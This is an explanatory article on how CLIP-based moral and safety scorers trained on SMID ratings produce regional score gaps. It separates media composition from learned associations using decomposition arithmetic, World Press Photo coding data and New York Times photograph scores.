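# Geographic disparities in AI moral and safety scorers, and how far they come from media training data

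## How a scorer works and how a place can lower its score

A scorer is a model that gives an image or text a number for some quality, such as how moral, safe, toxic or positive it is. Websites use scorers to catch abusive comments. Researchers use them to find violent or degrading web images when assembling training data for other AI systems, and social scientists use them on newspaper archives to study what the press shows. These collections are too large for people to look through, so the score often replaces a human judgement.

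Average scores differ between parts of the world. Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, found that New York Times photographs from the United States scored as more moral on average than those from Europe, Asia, Africa or the Middle East. Classifiers that look for toxic language can also give a sentence a different score when only the country name in it changes. One explanation is the source media, meaning the news, web pages and reference works that supply a model's training data. If they show a country mostly in war, disaster and poverty, a model may learn to treat signs of that country as signs of something bad. But a country's average can also be low without any such association, because the photographs accurately record a war there or because editors printed the war and left out most of what else happened. Telling these causes apart requires knowing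 how a scorer produces its score.

### From ratings to scores

The work of Zhu and colleagues is a convenient example because each step is simple. They began with 2,941 photographs that people had already rated for morality on a scale from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). A pretrained model, one that has already learned from a very large general collection, then turned each photograph into an embedding: a list of numbers, 512 of them in this case, by which the model represents the image. Next they fitted a small model that predicts the human rating from the embedding. They chose ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It looks for the weights W that minimise

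‖y − XW‖² + α‖W‖²

where y holds the human ratings, X holds the embeddings, and α sets how heavily the penalty counts. Without the penalty, 512 weights and a couple of thousand examples would leave the regression free to fit the quirks of particular photographs. They picked α by repeated cross-validation on 80% of the images and tested the result on the other 20%, where their best version accounted for about 68% of the variance in morality ratings. Finally they refitted the model on all the rated photographs and ran it over more than 466,000 New York Times images that nobody had rated. That is roughly 160 scored images for every rated one.

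A linear scorer is simple enough to reason about directly. The score of an image x is w·e(x) + b, where e(x) is its embedding, w the fitted weights and b a constant. Take two photographs of a family eating dinner that match in everything except where the family lives. Their scores differ by

w·[e(x in A) − e(x in B)]

The place changes the score only if it moves the embedding at least partly along w. Geographic information in the embedding doesn't affect the score if the fitted weights give it zero weight. A place cue is anything that indicates where a scene is or where a person comes from, such as a country name, building style, clothing or a caption. A counterfactual test measures the place's effect on the score by changing only the place cue in an input and recording how the score changes.

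Some scorers sort images into classes instead of predicting a rating. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, used the same rated photographs to build Q16, a detector of inappropriate images. They treated images with a mean rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as counterexamples, and fitted one reference embedding for each class. A new image gets the label of the closer reference embedding. A small effect of place therefore leaves most labels unchanged, but it can change the labels of images near the boundary.

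### CLIP and what its embeddings carry

Both scorers take their embeddings from CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million such pairs from the internet. One network computes an embedding for each image, and another computes one for each caption. In batches of 32,768 pairs, training adjusts both networks so that each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption and away from those of the other 32,767 captions. Training uses no predefined list of categories, so the embedding tends to capture whatever in a picture helps to match it with its caption. Clues to location help because web captions often name places.

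Radford and colleagues noticed while developing CLIP that it could recognise many places, so they tested how accurately it could locate photographs. For each photograph in a standard test set, they used only embeddings to find the closest match among a million reference photographs, then took that match's coordinates as their guess. The guess was within 25 kilometres of the true location for 33% of the photographs, within 750 kilometres for 62% and within 2,500 kilometres for 79%. This was about as accurate as several systems designed for the task, but less accurate than the best. Any regression on CLIP embeddings can therefore use information about location, even if its designers did not intend it to.

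Models probably recognize places in poorer regions less accurately. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and reports an average accuracy of 48.8% for developed regions and 41.7% for less developed ones. Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, often answered "São Paulo" for photographs taken elsewhere in Brazil. These models differ from CLIP, so the figures do not apply to it directly, but they suggest that a scorer could mistake where a photograph was taken and lower its score because of the wrong place.

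A good part of a scorer's moral judgement probably comes from the web data used to train CLIP, rather than from the human ratings. Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 classified more than 90% of test images correctly after training on only 60 rated photographs. With the full training set of 1,506, the best version reached 96%. They also compared versions of one older network design, which reached at most 85% after pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of images labelled by object, and 91% after pretraining on CLIP's image-caption pairs. CLIP's dataset is also larger, so the captions can't account for the whole improvement. Still, 60 photographs can hardly teach a model what cruelty looks like. Training on them more likely picks out a distinction already present in CLIP's embeddings. This makes the media explanation more credible, though the finding concerns harm and not differences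 between countries.

### The photographs and the people who rated them

The rated photographs in both cases come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which Crone, Bode and colleagues built for experiments in moral psychology and described in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* (2018). They asked 476 online workers, about 90% in the United States and 10% in India, to search Flickr and Wikimedia Commons for pictures of assigned concepts such as "Cruelty", "Teamwork" or "Theft", and added 362 images of their own. They then removed duplicates, images with restrictive licences, pictures of famous people and anything that viewers would have to read, which left 2,941 images.

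The 2,716 raters were 1,812 crowdworkers in the United States and 904 psychology students at the University of Melbourne. Each image received about 35 ratings on each scale. Crone and colleagues made sure that every image had ratings from liberals, conservatives and moderates among the American workers. They did not balance the raters by culture or country, and all of the raters lived in the United States or Australia, which are both rich and mostly English-speaking.

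Raters used eight scales, each from 1 to 5. One was morality, one was valence (how negative or positive the image is) and one was arousal (how calming or exciting). The remaining five came from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a handful of basic concerns:

- Care is about preventing or relieving suffering.
- Fairness is about cheating and exploitation.
- Ingroup is about loyalty to one's group and sacrifice for it.
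- Authority is about respect for superiors.
- Purity is about avoiding contamination, including through rules on sex and food.

On the foundation scales, raters judged how much a picture made them think about a topic such as "care / harm", whether it showed care or harm. A nurse dressing a wound and a massacre can therefore both score 5 on Care, and a region's photographs may score high simply because they show many wounded people. Only the morality and valence scales run from bad to good, and they correlate at 0.87 across the images. A "moral" score from SMID is thus close to a score for how pleasant a picture is, and a flooded village may score low although nobody in it has done wrong.

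Individual raters agreed only moderately about morality, but their average ratings are reliable by the usual statistical standard. Averaging removes the oddities of single raters but not a habit that most of them share, such as reading an unpaved street as a sign of neglect.

### Where geography enters

One way a place can lower its score is through CLIP's pretraining data. To gather it, Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and they kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. This cap keeps common words from dominating the dataset, but it cannot add pairs for a town that few people caption in English. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which infers countries from the places that captions mention, reports substantial disparities between regions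 in other image-caption datasets. Having few captions need not make a place look bad, but it can if those captions are all of one kind. If tourists and residents write most English captions about one city and war reporters write most of those about another, a model that learns from these pairs will place the second city's name and architecture close to words for fighting.

Something similar can happen on a smaller scale with SMID's 2,941 photographs. If most of the pictures of desert towns also showed soldiers or ruins, ridge regression could reduce its error by giving desert towns themselves a negative weight. Crone and colleagues did not code their images by country, but they expect the collection to reflect a relatively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) perspective. They give two reasons: Americans release photographs under Creative Commons licences more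 often than others do, and photographers everywhere record what catches their attention.

The raters, too, could recognise a place and judge the same scene more harshly because of it. Schramowski and colleagues warn that their detector may "primarily mirror the moral compass and social expectations" of SMID's annotators, so they advise against using it to delete images without human review. Such judgements can also be passed on to other models through training labels. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) trained a classifier on SMID for *MoralCLIP*, used it to label images from two larger collections, and then trained a new embedding model on 15,000 image-text pairs. Only 2,401 of those pairs came from SMID. The moral labels for the other 84% are predictions of what SMID's raters would have thought.

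Finally, a place's score depends on which material people choose to score. Photographs from one country may show funerals, while those from another show football. Captions also affect the score, because Zhu and colleagues' best model adds the caption's embedding to the image's, and a newspaper caption usually names the place.

Pretraining data, rated examples and raters all affect the score a photograph gets, while the choice of material affects which photographs are scored. Demographers and economists have long used an arithmetic method that can separate these two effects.

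### Splitting a gap in two

Sort the photographs of places A and B by subject. Let pA(c) be the share of A's photographs that show subject c, let mA(c) be their mean score, and define pB(c) and mB(c) likewise. The gap between the two overall means, A minus B, is then

gap = Σ [pA(c) − pB(c)] × mB(c) + Σ pA(c) × [mA(c) − mB(c)]

with both sums running over all subjects. The first sum is the composition effect, the part of the gap that arises because the photographs show different subjects. The second is the association effect, the part that remains when the subject is the same and only the place differs. The formula holds for any numbers whatever. It comes from adding and subtracting Σ pA(c) × mB(c), which is the mean that A's photographs would have if each subject scored as it does in B.

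Researchers have long made comparisons like this. In *Decomposition methods*, Giesecke and Jann give the example of how high one country's mortality would be with another country's demographic make-up. Economists use a related method, named after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, to estimate how much of the wage gap between men and women comes from differences in things like education. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that this method and the demographers' version, named after Evelyn Kitagawa, have the same aim but coincide only in special circumstances. The formula above is closer to Kitagawa's because it uses shares and means per category.

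An invented example shows how it works.

| Subject | Share in A | Mean score in A | Share in B | Mean score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 40% | 2.0 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Everyday life | 60% | 3.0 | 90% | 3.2 |
| All photographs | 100% | 2.60 | 100% | 3.08 |

The gap is 2.60 − 3.08 = −0.48, and it splits as follows:

composition = (0.40 − 0.10) × 2.0 + (0.60 − 0.90) × 3.2 = 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.36

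association = 0.40 × (2.0 − 2.0) + 0.60 × (3.0 − 3.2) = 0 − 0.12 = −0.12

Three quarters of the gap comes from the mix of subjects, and the rest comes from everyday life in A scoring a little lower than everyday life in B.

The split depends on the baseline. Weighting the difference in subjects by A's scores instead of B's, and the difference in scores by B's shares instead of A's, gives −0.30 for subjects and −0.18 for scores. The total is the same and both versions are valid, but an analyst should state which one they used.

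### What each part mixes together

Composition reflects both what happened in a place and what editors chose to show of it. A may have had a long war while B had none, or both may have had wars of similar size but only A's fitted the news values of the papers concerned. News values are the criteria by which journalists select events, such as negativity, closeness and the involvement of powerful countries. Either explanation could produce the same 40%, so the scores alone can't show which is right. An outside record, such as counts of conflict deaths, is needed to check whether places with similar events get similar coverage. Even then, it is unclear what the right share would be. If fighting affects one province out of twenty, it doesn't follow that 5% of a country's photographs should show it. An archive of photographs is never a random sample of life, as Crone and colleagues say of their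 own database.

The composition effect also depends on the scorer. It is −0.36 when conflict photographs score 2.0. If a milder scorer gave them 2.8 in both places, the same photographs would produce a composition effect of only −0.12.

The association effect is whatever the subject categories fail to explain, and because the categories are always coarse, it can include differences in composition within them. Suppose "everyday life" in the example includes queues for food, which score 2.3 in either place, while all other everyday scenes score 3.3 in either place. If queues make up 30% of A's everyday photographs and 10% of B's, the means are 3.0 and 3.2. The scorer then treats the two places identically, and finer categories would move the whole −0.12 into composition. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* gives the same caution about wages, where people usually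 attribute the unexplained part to discrimination although it also captures differences in unobserved variables.

Photographs can differ in subtle ways that no one has coded. When Zhu and colleagues removed the colour from SMID's images, their image-only model accounted for 62% of the variance in morality ratings, down from 67%. Colour evidently carries some of the signal, so light, dust or a cheaper camera might shift a score even though no one listed them as subjects. A counterfactual test avoids most of this problem by changing only the place cue. This is easy in text, where one country name can be swapped for another, but much harder in a photograph, because changing the place also changes other parts of the picture.

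It matters which part of the gap is large because each part needs a different remedy. Where the gap reflects real events, neither the scorer nor the newspaper needs fixing, but it would be a mistake to read a low average as a judgment of the people in the pictures. Where it reflects selection, the fix is up to editors or whoever samples the archive. Giving A's photographs the same mix of subjects as B's would raise A's mean from 2.60 to 2.90 and leave a gap of −0.18. Where it reflects a learned association, the model needs different pretraining data, a wider range of rated examples and raters, or a way of removing location from the embedding. Scoring A's photographs of everyday life the way B's are scored would raise A's mean to 2.72 and leave a gap of −0.36.

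A developer who attributed the full −0.48 difference to model bias could make the averages match by adding 0.48 to the score of every photograph from A. A battlefield in A would then score 2.48, while an identical one in B would score 2.0.

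## What press photographs show of each continent: World Press Photo, 1960 to 2020

The mix of subjects in a country's press photographs depends on what happens there and on what journalists consider worth printing. The classic account of journalists' choices is Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge's 1965 study of how four Norwegian newspapers covered crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed twelve news values, including negativity, closeness, the involvement of powerful countries, how unexpected an event is and how easy it is to interpret. They also expected strength on one value to make up for weakness on another. News from a poor and distant country is weak on closeness and power, so it has to be striking in some other way, as bad news usually is.

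*Whose Pictures, Whose Reality?* (2021), a study by three researchers at Leipzig University, explains that later researchers revised the list and extended it to pictures. Negativity remains one of the most effective criteria, partly because people rarely disagree about whether a disaster is bad and partly because bad events tend to be surprising. Patrick Rössler and colleagues found in 2011 that photojournalists rank emotion, prominence, technique and surprise highest in a news photograph, while audiences rank aggression, technique, damage and emotion highest. A picture of a family eating dinner can have good technique and perhaps some emotion, but a picture of a burning building will usually rate higher on the other criteria.

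Every country has anniversaries, so comparing their coverage shows how these criteria work. *Beyond Afro-pessimism?* (Nothias, 2015) examines how British and French newspapers covered the fiftieth anniversaries of African independence between 2007 and 2012. The British press wrote most about Nigeria's, with 24 articles, after a car-bomb attack killed at least ten people during the festivities. French newspapers covered Mali's largely because a French minister attended. The Guardian gave Zimbabwe's thirtieth anniversary a large spread, while Cameroon's fiftieth "just came and went", according to the paper's correspondent David Smith. He attributed the difference partly to the colonial link, the ease of getting to Zimbabwe and Robert Mugabe's fame. Among the most covered stories, only Ghana's celebration made the news without a disaster, a controversy or a Western guest. Newspapers were right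 to report the bombing in Nigeria, but peaceful anniversaries received much less coverage for readers or models to learn from.

Once journalists have picked an event, they also choose how to present it. Robert Entman's influential 1993 definition describes this choice, which he calls framing, as making some aspects of a situation more prominent in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. A model that learns from captioned photographs can therefore pick up an evaluation along with the scene. *Exploring the media representation of poverty in Darfur, Western Sudan* (2026) shows that framing can vary between outlets. In about 65% of the items its researchers sampled from international outlets, poverty in Darfur appeared as a consequence of war. Arabic-language outlets used that frame too, but a quarter of their coverage blamed government corruption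 and 15% showed Darfuris as resilient. The researchers picked the 250 items by hand, so the percentages describe their sample and not the outlets as a whole. Still, a model trained on one group of outlets would learn from a different portrayal of Darfur than a model trained on the other.

### Sixty years of contest photographs

World Press Photo is an annual contest that Dutch photojournalists started in 1955, and it has become the most prestigious in the profession. In 2021, 4,315 photographers from 130 countries entered 74,470 images. Juries choose a few hundred, which go into a travelling exhibition and a yearbook. The Leipzig researchers coded all 11,789 photographs in the available yearbooks from 1960 on. Few other collections cover the whole world for so long under a single procedure.

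To build the codebook, two coders separately sorted the 62 winners of the contest's top award into groups, then compared results and agreed on six subjects. Conflict was the largest, with 29 winners. Four more, taken mostly from the yearbooks' own categories, brought the total to ten. Conflict includes terrorism and the long-term consequences of war as well as fighting, and the coders put the 2015 winner, which shows migrants in Hungary, under it. They also recorded whether a photograph showed violence, an accident, misery (such as hunger) or suffering (such as illness), and called it negative if it did. In trial runs, the coders' agreement, where 1 is perfect, exceeded 0.9 for most judgements about content but only 0.8 for subject and type of negativity. That is still good, but the main results depend on those two judgements.

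The table gives the results for the 11,684 photographs with a known continent. The last column is a new calculation from the researchers' counts.

| Continent | Photographs | Conflict | Negative | Negative, if only the mix of subjects differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,394 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Asia | 2,507 | 36.9% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| South America | 549 | 14.6% | 54.1% | 44.0% |
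| North America | 2,319 | 9.0% | 40.0% | 39.5% |
| Europe | 4,704 | 9.8% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Australia/Oceania | 211 | 0.5% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

Conflict is about four times as common in photographs from Asia as in those from Europe or North America. The researchers measured the overall link between continent and conflict with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect one). For a yes-or-no variable it is

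V = √(χ² / N) = √(1106.2 / 11,684) ≈ 0.31

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if continent made no difference, and N is the number of photographs. By the usual conventions this is a medium-sized effect. The contest rewards series as well as single pictures, so many of the photographs come from the same story and are not independent of each other. The significance tests therefore make the result look more certain than it is, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

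Negative photographs are distributed differently from conflict photographs. North America has a slightly smaller share of conflict photographs than Europe but a much larger share of negative ones, because many of its pictures show suffering and social problems. South America has half Africa's share of conflict photographs but about the same share of negative ones. The kinds of negativity also differ. Violence accounts for 59% of Asia's negative photographs, misery for 41% of Africa's and accidents for 24% of Europe's. A scorer that judged only wrongdoing should treat a massacre and a car crash differently, but one trained on ratings that barely distinguish "immoral" from "unpleasant" may treat them alike.

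The mix of subjects accounts for most of the difference in negativity between Europe and both Africa and Asia. Worldwide, 85% of conflict photographs are negative, compared with 14% of sports photographs. The last column of the table shows the share of each continent's photographs that would be negative if each of the ten subjects had its worldwide rate. Africa's actual share is 26 points higher than Europe's, and the mix of subjects accounts for about 17 of those points. It accounts for 24 of the 29 points between Asia and Europe.

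The other nine points of the gap between Africa and Europe come from differences between photographs on the same subject. A photograph labelled "politics" might show a candidate waving in one place and police beating a protester in another. No AI scorer was used in this comparison, so model bias can't explain any of the nine points, though the coders may have judged African scenes more harshly.

### Development, war and the calendar

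The researchers also grouped countries by Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. The table shows what share of each group's photographs had conflict as their subject.

| Development level | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5.2% | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| High | 35.5% | 36.0% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 28.9% | 31.0% | 31.6% |
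| Low | 43.6% | 30.3% | 22.6% |

In the last decade, conflict appears in 22.6% of photographs from the lowest development group and 3.1% of those from the highest. But conflict does not rise steadily as development falls. Its share was largest in the medium group in that decade and in the high group in the decade before. The clearest divide is between the richest countries and all the others.

The share of negative photographs differs in a similar way. *Whose Pictures, Whose Reality?* reports 598 negative photographs from the low group of countries between 1990 and 2019, and 587 from the very high group, which contains the richest countries and had about twice as many photographs overall. Negative photographs therefore made up 63% of the low group's total and 31% of the very high group's.

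Some of this plainly follows events. Yugoslavia and Russia both counted as highly developed in the 1990s, and the wars in Kosovo and Chechnya probably help to explain the 35.5% in that decade. Violence also made up 67% of Europe's negative photographs in the 1990s, compared with 43% in the 1980s and 42% in the 2000s, so European jurors and photographers did not avoid showing violence in Europe when it was at war.

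This does not establish that coverage is in proportion to deaths. A contest could include photographs of every war and still have ten times as many photographs per death from one country as from another. The researchers compared their counts with an index of development, which doesn't measure how many people a war killed or how long it lasted. The difference between 3.1% and 22.6% therefore reflects both an unequal distribution of wars and an unequal distribution of attention, in unknown amounts. Separating the two would require matching the photographs to a record of conflict deaths by country and year.

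Fashions in photojournalism also affect what the archive shows. Negative photographs rose from 30% of the yearbooks in the 1960s to 51% in the 2010s, with a dip in the 1970s. Over the last three decades, photographs of conflict fell from 28% to 14%, while social documentary (pictures of problems such as poverty, migration or discrimination) grew from 8% to 21%. Scores from this archive could suggest a moral decline in the world when much of the change was in what photographers and juries found important.

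### Who takes the pictures and who picks them

From the contest's start to 2020, Europe supplied 64% of its jurors, North America 15% and Africa 5%. European entrants won 53% of placements, North Americans 31% and Africans 3%, and 56 of the 71 African placements went to South Africa. The Leipzig researchers found 962 photographs of Africa by Europeans or North Americans and 375 by Africans. The proportions for Asia were almost the same.

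The number of entrants explains only part of this. American photographers won 3.17 placements per 100 entrants, and Chinese photographers won 0.40. Training, equipment and access could all contribute, but so could the jury's taste. The researchers cite a history by Shi Li, in which Chinese photographers submitted many images but won nothing until they had more contact with Western photography, mostly after 1978.

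The published comparisons don't show whether outsiders made Africa look worse than Africans would have, because they relate photographers' origins to the places they photographed and not to the subjects they chose. African photographers who want to win may also send what they think the jury likes. The European share of jurors fell from 88% in the 1960s to 48% in the 2010s, while the proportion of negative photographs grew. Many other things changed in those years, so this is weak evidence about what jurors prefer, but it suggests that changing who sits on the jury may not be enough to bring gentler pictures.

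### How far a contest stands for the news

Juries look for exceptional pictures. "There's blood every year", wrote Diego Goldberg, who chaired the 2005 jury. In the 2010s the yearbooks printed about 160 photographs a year, roughly 0.2% of the number entered in 2021. The Leipzig researchers acknowledge that they could not examine the rejected entries, so they do not know whether the imbalance comes from the jury or from what photographers submit. They think the contest distils photojournalism in general, because everyone involved works in the profession and follows its routines. That seems plausible for the kinds of pictures photographers admire, but much less so for how often each kind appears, because a daily newspaper also has to fill its business, travel and sports pages. The archive of New York Times images that researchers have scored for morality may well contain a milder mix.

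The contest cannot have influenced image models much by itself, because its yearbooks hold fewer than 12,000 photographs, far fewer than CLIP learned from. The study matters as evidence of professional habits that also shape much larger collections. There is a long-running argument, mostly about Africa, over how strong those habits are in everyday coverage.

### The argument over Africa's image

Scott (2017), in *The myth of representations of Africa*, examined the evidence that Western media show Africa mainly as a place of war, hunger and disease, which many researchers treat as settled. He looked for every English-language study published from 1990 to early 2014 that systematically analysed American or British media content about Africa, and found 163. More than half dealt with one or more of the same six countries, while 28 countries had no study of their own. Of 19 studies on Rwanda,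 18 concerned the 1994 genocide and its aftermath. The New York Times was included in 38 of the 43 studies that looked at American newspapers. Only one of the 163 studies covered radio, and only one covered the Sun, a British tabloid with a very large readership.

Scott argues that scholars then stretched these findings. Melissa Wall, for example, wrote that research "consistently confirms" an image of backwardness and violence, and cited two earlier works. The first had chosen its cases because they involved pestilence, famine, death or war. The second covered only South Africa and Liberia, in a period that ended 17 years before Wall wrote. About half of all the studies were about crises, and Scott suspects that this leads people to think coverage is mostly about crises too. He says nobody has measured when Africa appears in the news, so arguing that researchers study crises because that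 is when it appears assumes what is in dispute. He does not deny that objectionable coverage exists, or that parts of the media may generally tend towards it.

Scott's criticism of case selection does not apply to the World Press Photo study, whose researchers coded whole yearbooks rather than selecting coverage of wars. His warning against generalising from a few elite outlets does apply, and it is more serious for image scorers than for newspaper research because the scorers' training data comes from across the web. Only two of the 163 studies he reviewed looked at travel magazines and websites, which presumably supply many of the web's pictures of African beaches and wildlife. Even within World Press Photo, Elisabeth König's study of 102 photographs of Africa found that nature pictures tended to romanticise the continent while pictures of its people conveyed instability. A model trained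 on such pictures could learn to rate a savanna highly and a street in the same country poorly.

Nothias tested several common complaints about coverage of Africa against articles on the independence anniversaries, a subject that did not require anyone to write about war. The articles gave little support to some of them. Words about tribes or ethnicity appeared in 8% of articles and words about darkness or gloom in 6%, although critics often describe both as standard. British newspapers quoted about twice as many Africans as Westerners, and French ones quoted equal numbers. But 49% of articles used words about violence and death, 55% about social and political instability and 34% about poverty, compared with 21% about progress and achievement. Nearly half the articles also treated Africa as a single unit at some point, for instance by presenting Ghana's history as "the tale of modern Africa".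 An article that mentions Nigeria beside "killed" and "corrupt" can be damaging as training data for a model that learns from which words occur together, even if the article's tone is fair.

Coverage of Africa has also changed. Bunce (2016), in *The International News Coverage of Africa*, compared 426 articles from 1994 and 2013 in four newspapers from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. The share of negative articles fell from 52.7% to 31.7%, and the share of positive ones rose from 10.8% to 29%. She also coded 892 reports on eight large countries by AFP, AP and Reuters, news agencies that supply much of the world's foreign news. In those reports, humanitarian stories fell from 17.3% of subjects to 1.9%, while business rose from a fifth to more than a third.

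Several details qualify this improvement. The Rwandan genocide made coverage in 1994 unusually negative, although humanitarian stories fell from 33 to 10 even without those connected to it. The newspaper sample includes only articles with "Africa" in the headline, so it would miss a report on a massacre if the headline named only the country. Most of the growth in business news came from Reuters, which was competing with the financial news company Bloomberg. Conflict reports rose from 63 to 97, or from about 12% of subjects to 19%. As Bunce observes, such differences reflect the markets that news companies compete in as well as events. They may also matter less for pictures than for text, since a report on bond prices rarely needs a photographer.

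A more recent survey scores the choice of subject separately from its treatment. For *Global Media Index for Africa*, Chuma, Nyaku and colleagues (2024) coded over 1,000 online articles that 20 international outlets published in the second half of 2022. No outlet scored above 57% for variety of topics, and most of the coverage was about politics, poverty and corruption. But every outlet scored at least 80% for avoiding stereotypes, and only one scored below 75% for balance. Africa No Filter, which campaigns against stereotyped stories about Africa, co-published the index, and the percentages depend on how the researchers defined a good spread of topics. But a campaign group has little reason to flatter the outlets on stereotypes, so those high scores are more believable. Even so, Chuma and colleagues suggest that a closer reading might show the balance to be superficial, and Nothias, who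 read the anniversary coverage closely, found faults in the writing as well as in the choice of events.

Larger samples could answer part of Scott's objection. In *Disrupting or Conforming*, Madrid-Morales (2026) uses software to group about 250,000 YouTube videos from twelve international broadcasters by theme, instead of starting from a crisis that a researcher has picked. He asks whether news on YouTube departs from older coverage of Africa and whether newer broadcasters such as Al Jazeera, China's CGTN and Turkey's TRT World tell different stories, which he describes as still contested. News broadcasters are only one part of the media Scott wants researchers to examine, but a collection this large can include countries and quiet weeks that earlier studies left out. Madrid-Morales also runs sentiment analysis on viewers' comments, which needs particular care because a sentiment classifier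 is itself a scorer. If it rates a comment lower for naming Somalia than for naming Sweden, its bias will look like the audience's.

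## A moral scorer applied to New York Times photographs

Zhu and colleagues ran their moral scorer on New York Times photographs from 2010 to 2018. A daily newspaper prints many more ordinary pictures than a photography contest rewards, so its archive is a better guide to what readers usually see. Photographs from New York and the rest of the United States scored as more moral than those from Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, which Zhu and colleagues call implicit bias in the news. They also say that most of the newspaper's pictures from Africa and the Middle East show war and its aftermath, which would make much of the difference a composition effect. But the scorer also takes the newspaper's captions as input, and these can name the place and so add an association effect.

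### What captions add to the scorer

The scorer learned to predict human ratings of the photographs in SMID. These photographs have no captions, so Zhu and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure AI to write one for each. They also tried Google's Vertex AI, but its safety restrictions stopped it from captioning some sensitive images.

They then compared several ways of turning a photograph or its caption into numbers. The simplest was to count the words in the caption. They also tried six versions of SBERT, a family of sentence encoders, and CLIP's text network. For the photographs, they used CLIP's image network, once in colour and once in greyscale. They also tried adding the CLIP embedding of each photograph to that of its caption.

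For each option they fitted six ridge regressions, one for morality and one for each of the five moral foundations. They tested the regressions on a fifth of the photographs, about 588. The table gives R², the share of the variance in human ratings of the test photographs that the predictions account for.

| Input to the regression | R² for morality | Average R² over six scales |
|---|---|---|
| Caption, word counts | 0.375 | 0.377 |
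| Caption, best SBERT version | 0.452 | 0.429 |
| Caption, CLIP | 0.431 | 0.433 |
| Greyscale image, CLIP | 0.625 | 0.586 |
| Colour image, CLIP | 0.674 | 0.627 |
| Colour image and caption, CLIP | 0.676 | 0.632 |

The picture matters far more than the caption. Adding a caption to the colour image raises the average only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the gain for morality alone is 0.0013. On Fairness, the image and caption together do slightly worse than the image alone. A single test on 588 photographs can't establish differences this small. Zhu and colleagues still chose the combined version for the newspaper photographs because it had the highest average. An image-only scorer would have been about as accurate on the test photographs and could not have responded to a place name in a caption.

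Captions may also influence the score considerably despite the small gain. Azure's captions were generated from the pictures, so they contain little that the image embedding lacks and could affect a prediction without improving it much. A journalist's caption often contains facts not visible in the picture, so it may change the score in ways the SMID test did not measure.

### The newspaper photographs

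The photographs come from GoodNews, a dataset for training programs to write news captions. Biten, Gomez and colleagues (2019) built it for *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* by collecting about 466,000 photographs, with their captions and articles, through the newspaper's public interface. Zhu and colleagues grouped the photographs by the newspaper section in which each article appeared. For the regional comparison, they used six sections (New York, the United States, Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East), with none for Latin America.

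Tran, Mathews and Xie (2020) found errors in GoodNews while building a larger dataset from the same newspaper for *Transform and Tell*. Some images came from the sidebar that recommends other articles and were unrelated to the article they were filed under. A picture of a Brooklyn restaurant could therefore count as a picture from Africa. These errors probably make regional differences look smaller, because they mix similar recommended pictures into every section.

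Grouping photographs by newspaper section is also different from grouping them by place. The New York section covers local news, including much everyday life, while the Africa section holds what the foreign desk thought worth reporting to Americans. Pictures of a Kenyan marathon runner or a South African vineyard may well appear under sport or travel, where the regional comparison would miss them. American sport and travel pictures are also left out, but the domestic sections still have local features to balance the crime and accidents. The six averages therefore compare the output of news desks, and they are not averages for everything the newspaper published about each region.

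### The regional scores

Zhu and colleagues report the scores by region and year, and their text summarises them by placing the two domestic sections above the four foreign ones. They add that photographs from Africa and the Middle East score higher than the others on Care and Purity. They give two captions as examples, one about the treatment of children after a gas attack and another that reads "Rebels with the body of the commander".

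The Care and Purity scales measure whether a picture brings those topics to mind, so a high score is not a negative judgment. Of the five news topics that Zhu and colleagues compared, health photographs score highest on Care, Purity and morality. The African and Middle Eastern pictures combine high Care with low morality, and that combination suggests suffering. The caption words that best predicted Care in SMID support this reading, since they included "crashed", "destroyed" and "explosion".

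Purity is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues suggest that health photographs may score high on it because many show people praying. Prayer and religious dress could raise the scores of Middle Eastern photographs too, without any connection to war. The regression also predicts Purity less accurately than most of the other scales, with an R² of 0.58.

The results for news topics suggest how large a difference between averages is likely to be. On a morality scale from 1 to 5, health averages 3.28, sports 3.12, business 3.10, and science and technology 3.09, so the widest gap is 0.19 points. *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making*, a laboratory experiment, took its "moral" pictures from SMID images rated above 3.5 and its "immoral" ones from those rated below 2.5. The widest topic gap is about a fifth of the distance between those cut-offs. A regional gap of 0.2 would be slightly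 larger than any gap between these topics, but it wouldn't mean that a typical picture from one region looked immoral and a typical picture from another looked moral.

With this many photographs, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Business and technology differ by less than 0.01 points, but with published standard errors of 0.0020 and 0.0038, that difference is about two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance. The published standard errors are probably also too small, because they treat every photograph as independent. Tran and colleagues counted 462,642 images from 257,033 articles, or 1.8 per article, and many articles cover the same event, such as a war, which can supply thousands of related pictures.

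In the conference paper, Zhu and colleagues report bootstrap tests for the differences between topics but not for those between regions. These tests estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a regional gap of a tenth of a point or more, but a test that resampled whole events would show how much the result depends on a few wars.

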